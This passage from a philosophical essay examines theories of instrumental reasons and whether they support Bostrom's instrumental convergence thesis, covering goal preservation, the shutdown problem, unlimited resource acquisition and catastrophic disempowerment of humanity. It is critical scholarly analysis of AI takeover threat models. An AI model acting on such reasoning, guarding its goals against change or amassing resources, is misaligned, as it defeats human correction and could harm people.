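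Bedke doesn't count such actions as means either, but this argument doesn't convince him. As with the second drug, someone who does count them could say that the end gives just as much reason to do nothing. If the end has a weight of 10 and avoiding the shock has a weight of 1, the reasons to press the button total 10 and the reasons not to press it total 11. On Lin's view, the totals are 0 and 1. The blog post calls this difference merely verbal, which seems right, because the same choice always comes out ahead by the same margin on both views.

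But anyone who gives this reply must treat the missile-defence case the same way. If an end gives you a reason to do nothing when it would come about anyway, then doing nothing more about the warhead must inherit 0.5g. That is more than the 0.4g that the pulse gets from its chance of helping, so doing nothing would beat sending the pulse, which is absurd. To avoid this, the pulse and the second interceptor must also get weight from the cases in which the first interceptor stops the warhead. Their weights then become 0.7g and 0.75g, as on the zero baseline, which favours the second interceptor. So the reply can keep the claim that causing an end always gives a reason, but not the claim that the reason's strength depends on the chance of being the cause.

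A commenter on the blog post raises a different objection. Suppose someone can get what she wants by pressing either of two buttons. The slightest drawback to one button would make it better to press the other, so the argument seems to show that she has no reason to press either. The blogger replies that she has a reason to press one or the other, and so a reason not to leave both unpressed. Julie's corresponding reason would be to either press her button or not press it, which she will do whatever happens.

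Bedke's formula allows a simpler reply. If pressing neither button would leave the woman without what she wants, pressing either one is better than her worst option, so the full weight of the end passes to each. Julie will get what she wants whether or not she presses her button, so she has no worse option and no weight passes to pressing it. A reason needs to be able to outweigh a cost in comparison with at least one alternative, not every alternative.

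The verdict on the second drug also depends on the alternatives. If the doctor is going to give the first drug anyway, giving the second as well inherits no weight from the reason to relieve the pain. But if she could also withhold both, giving both is better for the pain than giving neither, so it inherits the full weight of that reason. That is correct about giving the pair, but it doesn't show any reason to add the second drug to the first.

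### Stegenga's likelihood ratio

Stegenga's likelihood ratio, P(A given E) divided by P(A given not-E), also measures strength. The further it is above 1, the more of the reason passes from the end to the action. It handles superfluous means well. Stegenga's example is Beth, who is so clever that she aces logic exams without studying. Studying barely changes her chance of doing well, so the ratio is about 1 and almost no reason passes to studying.

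He offers it as an improvement on a simpler measure, the end's probability given the action minus its probability beforehand. Kolodny had complained that this difference shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to act. Stegenga uses Bayes' theorem to rewrite his ratio as:

[P(E given A) ÷ P(not-E given A)] ÷ [P(E) ÷ P(not-E)]

P(A), the probability that the agent will act, has cancelled out, and Stegenga concludes that the ratio isn't sensitive to it. But the ratio still contains P(E), which depends on how likely the agent is to act. Stegenga's example has two students, Diligent Deb, who studies every night, and Slacker Sara, who watches television. Suppose that studying would raise either student's chance of doing well in an exam from 0.3 to 0.8, and that Deb has a 0.95 chance of studying and Sara a 0.1 chance. The ratio is then about 1.2 for Deb and 7.4 for Sara. On Bedke's formula, if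 not studying is the worst thing either could do, each student's reason to study has half the weight of their reason to do well.

Stegenga welcomes this kind of difference because it would be sensible to advise Sara to study but pointless to advise Deb to. That is true of advice, but if the ratio measures the strength of a reason, Kolodny's complaint applies again, since Deb has less reason to study only because she is likely to do it.

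Stegenga also claims that the ratio gives better results than simple probability-raising in some cases. He grants that buying a lottery ticket slightly raises your chance of getting rich and that suicide raises your chance of not being hungry this afternoon, but he calculates a ratio below 1 for both. Those ratios can't be right, because the ratio is above 1 whenever an action raises the probability of the end.

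The mistake is easiest to see in the lottery case. He supposes that 0.1% of rich people got their money by winning a lottery and that 30% of everyone else has bought a ticket, and divides the first figure by the second to get 0.0033. But the numerator should be the share of rich people who have bought a ticket, including those who lost and got rich some other way. His treatment of suicide has a similar flaw, since he counts only people who kill themselves to avoid hunger.

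Another problem is that the ratio is undefined when an action guarantees its end, because P(A given not-E) is then zero. Stegenga suggests either subtracting one probability from the other instead of dividing, or accepting that no action is certain to succeed.

Even when the ratio is well defined, it exaggerates small increases in the probability of an end that is already likely. Suppose two equally important ends each have an even chance of coming about. One action would raise the chance of the first to 0.99 and leave the second alone, and another would raise both to 0.9. The second action is plainly better, since it achieves 1.8 of the two ends on average, compared with 1.49 for the first. But the ratios are 99 and 1 for the first action and 9 and 9 for the second, so the first scores higher whether we add them or multiply them. Bedke's formula ranks the second action higher.

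### Whether weight has to be proportional

Schroeder defends a version of the Humean theory of reasons, on which every reason depends on some desire of the agent's. But he rejects what he calls Proportionalism, which Humeans usually add to the theory. This is the view that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire and the better the action promotes it. He admits that Proportionalism fits ordinary cases like the three routes, but thinks it fails as a general theory.

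One of his examples is Aunt Margaret, who wants above all to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. To do it, she has to build a spacecraft. If Proportionalism and the Humean theory are both true, it seems she ought to start building one in her backyard, which would be crazy.

Schroeder also worries that Proportionalism could make moral reasons too weak. If murder is wrong, everyone has a weighty reason not to commit it, whatever they want. He hopes to show that acting morally promotes nearly any desire at least slightly, so that everyone has some reason to do it. But on Proportionalism, that reason might be as weak as your reason to take Compromise when it has almost no chance of getting you home by six.

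In his own view, a weighty reason is one we ought to place a lot of weight on when deliberating, and whether we ought to do so depends on further reasons. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt. You have a good reason to believe he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, you have a reason to place less weight on what you saw. If their mother says the twin is in Bangkok, you have a reason to place less weight on the twin's existence, unless she is a notorious liar, and so on until there are no further complications.

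This is a good description of how we reason about Tom, but it doesn't count against proportional weight, because each new fact also changes the probability that Tom took the book. Aunt Margaret's case isn't a problem for Bedke either. He doesn't assume that desires supply the reasons for ends, so he can say that there is little or no reason to decorate Mars, however badly she wants to. Her case is an objection to measuring reasons by the strength of desires, not to multiplying by a difference in probability.

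The two views conflict about murder. If refraining from murder only slightly promotes most of a person's desires, Bedke's formula passes on only a little of each desire's weight. Schroeder needs the weight to come from somewhere else, and he leaves most of that explanation to his book *Slaves of the Passions*. Someone who doesn't think that all reasons come from desires can give the easier answer that there is a weighty final reason not to murder. Not all Humeans have followed Schroeder. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that they should keep Proportionalism, which it calls clearly intuitive for a Humean. If Schroeder is right, there could be a weighty reason for an action that barely promotes a goal, whereas Bedke's formula allows this only if the goal itself matters enormously.

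## Whether having a goal gives a reason at all

Bedke can deny that Aunt Margaret has any reason to build her spacecraft. Promotionalists must accept that she has one if building it promotes her goal, so they can dispute only how much that reason weighs.

### Reasons from nothing

Critics object that if goals generate reasons, reasons are too easy to come by. In Rippon's example, you have no reason to drink a glass of petrol, but on this view you could give yourself one by forming the bizarre intention to fill your stomach with liquid of any kind. Rippon calls this the Bootstrapping Problem, a name that goes back to Bratman's work in 1981.

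Evil goals are a harder case for the view that having a goal gives a reason. Raz thinks a would-be murderer doesn't gain a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. On Raz's view, the goal gives him no reason at all to buy poison, not even one that other reasons outweigh.

Schroeder calls the disputed principle Schema Detach: if someone has an end, and an action is a necessary means to it, then there is a reason for her to take that action. In his two apparent counterexamples, one person's end is to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn, and another's is to become the world's most prolific axe-murderer. The first seems to have no reason to start counting, and the second seems to have no reason to practise his swing, but promotionalism implies that both do.

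Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, raises the problem that if adopting an end were always enough to give you a reason to pursue it, then in one sense you couldn't go wrong in deciding what to aim at. But people who agonise over what to do with their lives usually think there is something to get right. The problem doesn't depend on strange or horrible examples.

### Value, the will and desire

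Raz holds that reasons come from what is valuable. A beautiful piece of music gives people a reason to listen to it, whether or not listening is one of their ends. People with worthless ends still act intelligibly, he argues, because having an end normally involves believing that it is worth having. On this view, a murderer mistakenly believes that he has a reason to kill and therefore a reason to buy poison.

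Raz's is a good account of people, who tend to think well of their own projects, but it fits Bostrom's sand-counter less well. An artificial agent might work steadily towards a full count without any belief about whether counting sand is worthwhile. Raz would then have to deny that counting is the agent's end, or find another way to make sense of what it does.

Christine Korsgaard reached a related conclusion in 1997. She argued that there can't be a norm telling us to take the means to our ends unless there are also norms about which ends to have. If your willing an end gives you a reason to take the means, you must regard your willing it as making the end worth pursuing, which already commits you to a norm about ends. She looked for the source of such norms in the agent's own rational will, while Raz looks for it in the value of things.

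Donald Hubin replied for the Humeans in 2001 that they are trying to say how it is rational for people to act given what they care about, not what people should do in an unqualified sense. He argued that the question of what is rational can have an answer even if what people care about has no merit. This seems a fair defence of a theory of rationality, but it doesn't show that anything counts in favour of buying the poison, which was the issue in the murder example.

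Schroeder is willing to accept that the grass-counter has a reason to count. He distrusts any intuition that there is no reason to do something, because we would have the same intuition if the reason were very weak, like the reason to eat your car. Rippon thinks that anyone who accepts such reasons must explain, among other things, why a bad end should give a weaker reason than a good one if having the end is what generates the reason. Schroeder can answer that the weight of a reason depends on further reasons for giving it weight, not on the strength of the desire.

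The other is why someone who skilfully pursues a pointless end seems, in one respect, just as rational as someone who pursues a good one. If the grass-counter's reasons are so weak that a sensible person would ignore them, it is odd to give her any credit for following them. This is harder for Schroeder to answer, and it suggests that her skill doesn't consist in responding to reasons.

Sobel points out that many theorists who trace reasons to the agent's own concerns don't think every actual end generates a reason. They ask what the agent would want with much better information, so she can be mistaken about her reasons. If you would lose interest in the glass on learning that it contained petrol, you have no reason to drink it. But some strange goals could survive better information. The grass-counter could know everything about lawns and still want to count, and Bostrom's superintelligent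 agents are presumably well informed already. Revising the theory this way also means giving up the simple form of promotionalism, because an agent's reasons would depend on the goals it would have if it were better informed, not on its actual goals.

### Coherence as a substitute

Raz uses a conversation like the following to show why people are tempted to think that ends generate reasons. A woman has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but she cheerfully says that she has no intention of doing so. She is making some kind of mistake, even if the car would be a terrible purchase.

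John Broome and R. Jay Wallace tried to explain what is wrong with her without giving her a reason to make an offer. They relied on a distinction between two readings of the rule that you must intend whatever you believe to be a necessary means to an end you intend:

- Narrow scope: if you intend the end, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend the end, you intend the means.

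The wide-scope requirement applies to a combination of attitudes. Rippon offers a parallel. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But if the cat is in fact on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the cat could have been in the garden. Likewise, it doesn't follow from the woman's intention to buy the car that rationality requires her to plan an offer, since she could satisfy the requirement by giving up that intention.

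On this reading, means-end coherence requires much less of an agent than promotionalism would, because it covers only means that the agent believes to be necessary. If the woman could make her offer by phone or in person, she can be coherent without intending to phone, even though phoning would promote her goal. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality also covers means that aren't necessary. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory is too narrow in a different respect, because its requirements apply only to someone who is already acting intentionally. Brunero thinks people can also be irrational about an intention they haven't begun to act on. The woman and her car could be an example.

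The wide-scope requirement is also weaker because an agent can meet it by giving up the goal. According to promotionalism, the woman has a reason to make an offer as long as she has the goal of buying the car. If she drops the goal, the reason disappears, but she hasn't done what the reason favoured. She would meet the wide-scope requirement equally well by dropping the goal or by making the offer.

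### Whether reasons detach

Raz doubts that the wide-scope reading solves the bootstrapping problem. If there is a reason to either take the means or drop the end, taking the means is one way to conform to that reason, and Raz holds that people have a reason to do whatever conforms to their reasons. So the murderer has a reason to buy the poison after all. He also has a reason to drop his plan, though no reason to do both.

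Schroeder explains why wide-scopers might have overlooked this. If you ought to buy a gallon of milk and there are two brands, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A. But if you merely have a reason to buy milk, you plausibly have a reason to buy each brand. Philosophers who had worked out the wide-scope reading for "ought" seem to have assumed that it would work the same way for "reason".

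Raz's argument relies on the same idea as his facilitative principle, so Rippon can make the same objection, that Raz has misread "a reason to do one thing or the other". Stricter transmission principles would also avoid implying that the murderer has a reason to buy poison. If the reason to be coherent is a final one, Best Means Transmission gives him a reason to do whatever is part of every optimal way of becoming coherent. Buying poison isn't part of every such way, because he could drop the plan instead.

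This doesn't help with an agent that can't drop its end. Such an agent can be coherent only by intending the means. If it ought to be coherent, Ought Necessity implies that it ought to intend the means, however bad the end is. Broome later left open whether there is always a reason to do what rationality requires. If there isn't, there may be no reason that passes to the means. Jonathan Way, who defended the wide-scope approach in 2010, argued that several objections to it share an assumption about the kind of reasons behind the requirement, and that wide-scopers can reject this assumption.

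Raz's solution, developed from a suggestion of Bratman's, is that the woman who won't make an offer is malfunctioning. Her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons isn't working properly, as in people who dither or refuse to reconsider, but she flouts no reason. Schroeder replies that this doesn't solve Raz's problem. Raz calls proper functioning an ideal, and even if it had no value in itself, it would surely have some good effects. So there is presumably some reason to function properly, and one way to do that is to take the means to your ends or give up those ends. By the facilitative principle, the murderer then once again has a reason to buy poison.

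Schroeder seems right that Raz can't easily keep both the facilitative principle and his verdict on the murderer. Someone who rejects the principle can still accept that the woman is malfunctioning.

Raz also denies that instrumental irrationality is a distinct failing, because weakness of will can stop people from adopting ends they know they should adopt as well as from taking the means to their ends. Sobel thinks this is a reason to broaden the category rather than abolish it. Failing to follow your own advice, whether about ends or means, is different from giving yourself bad advice, much as an invalid argument differs from a valid one with false premises.

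### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge goal-content integrity, one of the five values on Bostrom's list, by arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

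In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, so when she stops painting, she isn't neglecting the means to anything she aims at.

The natural objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will lack a means you need later. Marian shouldn't throw away her brushes, for example. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because abandoning a goal can cause someone to fail to achieve it only after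 she no longer has it.

This answer seems to confuse failing to achieve an end with failing to take the means to it. People who do everything right can still fail through bad luck, so the irrationality can't lie in the eventual failure. On the wide-scope reading, Marian is incoherent on the first day if she intends the wall to be blue, believes that she must press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* has a stronger case with an agent that drops its goal immediately, since that agent need never intend the end while refusing the means. So means-end coherence permits an agent to abandon a goal, but not to keep it for now while knowingly letting it lapse later.

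Tenenbaum's theory suggests another reply. As Andreou (2023) explains, Tenenbaum thinks someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment within it. A painter who abandons one half-finished wall after another might be an example. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could have been irrational over the two days even if we can't find a moment when she was irrational.

A more technical objection concerns how an agent evaluates the future. Let V₀ be what the agent values now, Vₜ what it will value at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The agent could try to maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

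- V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …
- V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

A machine that uses the first sum judges the whole future by its present values, while one that uses the second judges each moment by the values it will have then. Suppose a machine that values paperclips can choose between two actions. Each would produce ten paperclips today, but one would also make the machine value cakes instead of paperclips from tomorrow. If the machine uses the first sum, it has a strong incentive to avoid that action, since it would then stop making paperclips. If it uses the second, it could accept the change, and could prefer even more a change to some goal that was trivially easy to achieve.

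*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the argument that the first kind of agent, which cares only about maximising its utility function, will never choose an action that it can foresee would alter that function. "Never" is a little too strong, because Bostrom describes a case where an agent changes its goals to make its promises credible to a trading partner. But the argument works when changing its goals brings the agent no such benefit.

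Southan replies that the claim is only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to abandon its goal. The timing problem, Southan says, doesn't concern any particular utility function and isn't a prediction about what agents will do. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and finds it plausible that people will build AI systems that protect their own goals. Some critics answer that an agent that doesn't care whether its goal survives never really had the goal. But Southan counts any end that an agent intends to bring about as a goal, so by that definition such an agent could have had one.

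An agent that judges the future by its present values will protect those values, whether or not rationality requires it to judge the future that way. But Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover a very wide range of intelligent agents, and if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, intelligence in the means-ends sense doesn't guarantee that an agent will judge the future by its present values.

### Ends that are not for promoting

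Promotionalism also assumes that the way to serve a goal is to promote it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon uses friendship to argue that valuing something often involves more than promoting it. Valuing friendship largely means being loyal to the friends one has, so someone who betrayed a friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much she valued friendship.

Philip Pettit, who favours promoting values, calls the alternative honouring them. Someone who promotes peace might enlist in a war that would leave the world more peaceful, while someone who honours peace might refuse to fight in it. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that different things call for different attitudes, such as love, respect or admiration, and that rational action expresses these attitudes adequately. Raz also thinks we have reasons to respect valuable things,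 for example by not damaging them, as well as reasons to engage with them.

If this is right, promotionalism leaves out some reasons. A pacifist's commitment to peace seems to give her a reason not to fight, even if her refusal makes peace less likely.

A promotionalist can reply by redescribing the pacifist's goal as that she herself not fight, rather than that there be peace. Refusing to fight promotes that goal. The new description has to mention the agent, and often the time as well. If a loyal friend's goal were to commit as few betrayals as possible over her lifetime, she would have a reason to betray one friend today to avoid betraying two tomorrow. Describing her goal as not betraying anyone now avoids this result.

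A sufficiently ingenious promotionalist can probably find a suitable goal for any pattern of behaviour. Anderson could still object that this gets the explanation wrong, because a loyal friend acts for her friend's sake and not to bring about a state of affairs in which she isn't a traitor. This is a serious objection because promotionalism is meant to explain why people have instrumental reasons, as well as when they have them. The objection matters less if we only want to predict what someone will do. But redescribing a goal also changes which means would help achieve it. For example, a great deal of money could help someone bring about peace, but she wouldn't need it if her goal were only not to fight today, since she could stay at home.

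### Whether a prediction needs reasons

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reconstructs Bostrom's argument about self-preservation as moving directly from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue, without mentioning reasons. That step depends on some fact about the agents, such as that they generally do what they believe will help.

Reasons of the kind Raz believes in wouldn't be enough to justify the step. If the value of great music gives everyone a reason to protect it, a sand-counting machine may have that reason too, but nobody would predict that the machine will therefore avoid destroying concert halls. Such reasons aren't necessary either, since a competent murderer will probably buy the poison whether or not anything counts in favour of buying it.

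Means-end coherence looks more promising, because it concerns how an agent's own attitudes fit together. But a coherent agent can ignore means that are helpful but not necessary, and it can drop a goal that has become too much trouble. To predict that it will acquire resources, we also have to assume that it will stick to its goal and choose actions that improve its chances, as Tarsney's expected-utility maximiser does. Whether it does both depends on how people build and train it. Promotionalism seems to support a more general conclusion about what any agent with a goal has reason to do, but the agent's design would still determine whether it acted on that reason.

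## How promotionalism seems to make convergence automatic

Bostrom ends his paper with an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. He writes that in many situations it would have a convergent instrumental reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources. Sharadin (2024) reconstructs the reasoning behind this remark, and later argues that it fails once we say exactly what promotion is:

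1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if, and because, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

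The first premise is promotionalism applied to a single action, and the second is a claim about what helps.

### Where the argument could go wrong

The argument is valid. If the second premise holds for a goal, then acquiring resources promotes that goal, so by the first premise an agent with that goal has a reason to acquire them. The conclusion therefore can't have more exceptions than the second premise.

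There may be far fewer exceptions among agents than among goals, because under promotionalism an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes at least one of its goals. Suppose, for illustration, that one goal in ten is an exception and that every agent has three goals, each picked independently. Only one agent in a thousand would then lack a reason to acquire extreme resources.

Sharadin notes that the argument needs only half of the first premise, namely that if an action promotes a goal, there is a reason to do it. So it doesn't matter if promotionalism overlooks some reasons, such as a friend's reasons to be loyal. Raz would still reject the argument, because he denies that merely having a goal gives anyone a reason to promote it. But for anyone who accepts promotionalism, whether the argument succeeds depends on the second premise.

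"Almost whatever" is a little stronger than Bostrom's official statement of the convergence thesis, which mentions only a wide range of goals. A wide range could still be a small share of all possible goals. But when Bostrom introduces the thesis, he writes that some objectives are useful for "almost any final goal", so the reconstruction seems fair.

The logic of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. If resources promote almost any goal, then you probably have a reason to acquire all the energy in the solar system. Superintelligence affects what an agent can do and how much effort it takes. Bostrom accepts that for agents without advanced technology, more resources may often not be worth the effort, and that a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything. But an agent that could build a self-reproducing space probe could gradually colonise much of the universe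 after building only the first one.

### Why the second premise looks nearly free

If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the second premise is easy to satisfy, because any increase in probability is enough. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of your goals whenever you press it. Everyone would have a reason to press it, whatever they wanted. Resources are less reliable than the button, but acquiring them would still promote an agent's goal even if it raised the chance of success by only one in a million.

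Resources can also help an agent that has no direct use for them. As Sharadin points out, an agent with more energy than it needs can sell the surplus and buy whatever would promote its goals. There is no obvious point at which having more would stop being useful.

This reasoning works only if somebody will take the surplus in exchange. An agent that had acquired everything would have nobody left to trade with. Bostrom's case doesn't depend on trade, however, because he thinks an agent with mature technology could convert matter and energy directly into things that serve almost any goal, such as faster computers, backup systems and defences.

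He also argues that an agent with a modest goal could use resources without limit. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to protect the planet, or to build computers that work out better ways of running it. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but Bostrom expects an agent that maximises expected utility to keep checking as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

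Sharadin concedes that a simple probabilistic view of promotion may lead to Bostrom's alarming conclusion even if we assume nothing about what the agent wants. That seems right, and it explains why convergence can look automatic. Once we accept promotionalism and think of promotion as raising a probability, we seem to need only ordinary facts about how useful resources are to reach that conclusion.

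### Older arguments of the same form

Kant's argument about mutual help has the same form, and so does Rawls's claim that people choosing principles of justice would want to secure a minimum of the primary goods, whatever else they wanted. Epistemic instrumentalists, who think that reasons for belief are instrumental, argue that believing what the evidence supports is useful for nearly any goal. Schroeder similarly hopes to show that acting morally promotes nearly any desire, and it helps him that an action needs to do little to count as promoting one.

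These optimistic conclusions are compatible with Bostrom's pessimistic one, although Sharadin contrasts them. An agent could have a reason to want a world in which people help one another and also a reason to take everything those people own. The arguments establish only that these reasons exist, not which is stronger. Schroeder accepts that he needs something else to explain the weight of the reason not to murder, and anyone who claims that Bostrom's reason is weighty also has to explain why.

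### Gum, pi and the middle class

Sharadin discusses the three goals in the following example, but the example itself and all its figures are invented. One agent wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, another wants to compute a vast number of digits of pi, and a third wants to stay middle class. Each can try to acquire no resources, a moderate amount or an extreme amount. Their chances of achieving their goals, allowing for the risk that the attempt to acquire resources goes wrong, are:

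| Goal | No resources | Moderate resources | Extreme resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying gum | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Computing digits of pi | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Staying middle class | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |

Bedke and Elson recommend using the worst available option as the baseline. On this baseline, an action promotes a goal if the agent could do something else that would make success less likely.

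For the agent who wants gum and the agent who wants digits of pi, acquiring nothing is the worst option, so acquiring extreme resources promotes both of their goals. For the agent who wants to stay middle class, acquiring extreme resources is the worst option, so it doesn't promote that agent's goal. Two of the three agents therefore have a reason to acquire extreme resources. If most other goals are like the first two, Bostrom's conclusion follows.

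But all three agents have a reason to acquire moderate resources. In this example, that reason is more convergent than the reason to acquire extreme resources, and it is not alarming.

If we add a fourth option, in which the agent destroys itself and has no chance of success, then acquiring nothing promotes the goal of buying gum, since a 0.10 chance is better than none. It already promoted the goal of staying middle class. So two of the three agents have a reason to acquire nothing, as many as have a reason to acquire extreme resources. On this account of promotion, it takes so little to have a convergent reason that agents have them for harmless options as well as dangerous ones.

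In a note, Sharadin mentions a referee's suggestion that Elson's account undermines Bostrom's argument, because acquiring extreme resources won't typically outrank everything else the agent could do. This seems mistaken. On Elson's account, an action only has to outrank something else the agent could do, and acquiring extreme resources outranks acquiring nothing for a great many goals. Snedegar, not Elson, requires a reason for an action to explain why it beats every alternative. Elson's account therefore supports the second premise, although it makes the conclusion less frightening.

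Bostrom might object to the figures for gum. His paperclip case suggests that an agent with extreme resources could always do a little more to make sure it buys the gum, so perhaps its chance of success should be 0.991. That would make acquiring extreme resources the best option for buying gum, by a tiny margin, but it wouldn't change which options promote the goal.

### What other principles would require

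A defender of convergence who relies on a transmission principle has to show that there is a reason to pursue each goal. Even if there is a final reason to do all three things in the example, the principles differ on whether that gives the agent a reason to acquire extreme resources.

Some of Kiesewetter and Gertken's principles concern sufficient means, and no option in the example guarantees success. To apply those principles at all, we have to count an option as sufficient if it gives the agent a chance. With that adjustment, and with self-destruction off the list again, the results are:

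| Principle | Buying gum | Computing digits of pi | Staying middle class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotionalism | Reason | Reason | No reason |
| Liberal Transmission | Reason | Reason | No reason |
| Optimal Means Transmission | Reason only if extreme resources are as good a means as moderate ones | Reason if extreme resources are an optimal means | No reason |
| Best Means Transmission | No reason | Reason if extreme resources are part of every optimal means | No reason |
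| Weak Reasons Necessity | No reason | No reason | No reason |
| Generic Instrumental Reason | No specific reason | No specific reason | No specific reason |

Weak Reasons Necessity gives the pi agent a reason to acquire some resources, since it has no chance without any. But it could succeed with a moderate amount, so extreme resources aren't necessary. The gum agent doesn't strictly need any resources, because it has a one in ten chance without them. (Perhaps a stranger will give it some change.)

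Optimal Means Transmission and Best Means Transmission depend on more than the probability of success, because efficiency and the agent's other final reasons also affect which means are optimal. Acquiring a fortune to buy a stick of gum is presumably inefficient, so only moderate acquisition would be optimal. Or suppose that the pi agent would cause a famine by acquiring extreme resources, and that there is a strong final reason not to cause one. Then acquiring them may not be an optimal means to computing digits of pi, even though it gives the agent the best chance of success. If so, these principles don't give the agent a reason to acquire them. On promotionalism, the agent still has a reason to acquire them, though the famine may give it a stronger reason not to.

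How much this helps depends on where final reasons come from. If they come from what is valuable, everyone has a final reason not to cause a famine, including an agent that wants only digits of pi. If they come only from an agent's own goals, the pi agent has no such reason, and acquiring extreme resources is probably its optimal means after all.

Generic Instrumental Reason gives the pi agent only a reason to take some means or other, and acquiring moderate resources would do as well as acquiring extreme ones.

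Liberal Transmission is the only transmission principle that agrees with promotionalism about all three agents, but it still requires a reason for each goal. Under any other transmission principle, a defender of convergence must also show that extreme resources are necessary for nearly every goal, or are part of an optimal way of achieving it, which is far harder than showing that they would help.

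Promotionalism also makes it easier to defend other items on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Even if that's right, an agent can have a reason to do something that rationality doesn't require. On the promotionalist's view, Marian has a reason to press the button that will preserve her goal, because pressing it makes a blue wall more likely.

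### What the conclusion leaves out

The argument doesn't establish how strong the reason to acquire extreme resources is. Sharadin follows the literature in asking only whether such reasons exist, but thinks they are probably extremely weak in most cases.

Bedke's formula suggests how weak these reasons could be. Suppose the paperclip agent is already 99.9999% certain that it has made its 32 paperclips, and one more check would raise this to 99.99999%. If the worst it could do is leave things as they are, the reason to check again has less than a millionth of the weight of the reason to make the paperclips.

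A very weak reason can still determine what an agent does if the agent has no opposing reason. This is why Bostrom's agent keeps checking. Its reason to acquire another planet's worth of computers is negligible, but it cares about nothing except paperclips, so it may have no reason to leave the planet alone. The weakness of these reasons should reassure us only if we also know that the agent cares about something else.

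The conclusion also doesn't compare acquiring extreme resources with anything else the agent could do. In the example, only the pi agent has more reason to acquire extreme resources than moderate ones. The gum agent has equal reason to acquire either, and the third agent has no reason to acquire extreme resources.

Suppose one agent has all three goals, they matter equally, and we can add up the weights. On Bedke's formula, the reasons to acquire moderate resources come to 0.89 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 2.09 times the weight of one goal. The reasons to acquire extreme resources come to 0.89 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.39 times that weight. Two of the agent's goals give it a reason to acquire extreme resources, but it has considerably more reason to stop at a moderate amount.

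Having several goals therefore makes an agent more likely to have the reason, but can make the agent less likely to act on it. To predict what the agent will pursue, we need assumptions about the contents and weights of all its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues this about self-preservation.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's argument is alarming only if agents will act on these reasons and go far enough to do enormous harm. Goal Realization is about what would help realize an agent's goals, and Goal Pursuit is about what agents are likely to do. Thorstad adds a third, stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

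The second premise of Sharadin's reconstruction is a version of Goal Realization about extreme resources. Together with promotionalism, it implies a claim about reasons, which does not establish Goal Pursuit. Nor does that claim amount to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, despite the word "extreme", because an agent can have a reason to do something extreme without being at all likely to do it.

Goal Pursuit requires assumptions about the agent. Thorstad points out that many arguments for it treat artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be accurate. The post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* also holds that claims about convergence depend on psychological assumptions. It distinguishes the claim that most goals would give an AI an incentive to do similar things, such as seek power, from the claim that most plans for achieving a hard goal, such as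 a major scientific advance, involve dangerous behaviour.

The claim about plans concerns only hard goals, so it might avoid the problem of modest ones. But even if most of the plans that would work are dangerous, we can't tell what an AI will do unless we know how it chooses between them. An AI that looked for the least disruptive plan might choose one of the few safe ones.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs further support because it is about how far agents will go. Most people pursue money to some degree, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing. To establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, we would have to show that artificial agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

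The comparison with people shows that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Pursuit, but not that artificial agents will have similar scruples. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a highly intelligent agent could have no scruples at all, and Bostrom's pi agent is meant to be an example. Thorstad argues that someone still has to give evidence that we are likely to build such agents, and that the usefulness of resources is not evidence of this.

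An existential catastrophe could also defeat the agent's own purposes, since, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* observes, it would greatly hinder many final goals. An agent that wants to buy gum at the corner shop needs the shop and someone to run it, and an agent that wants to be middle class needs other people. But an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, make paperclips or count sand needs neither shops nor other people.

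## Whether contrastive and fit-based promotion block the argument

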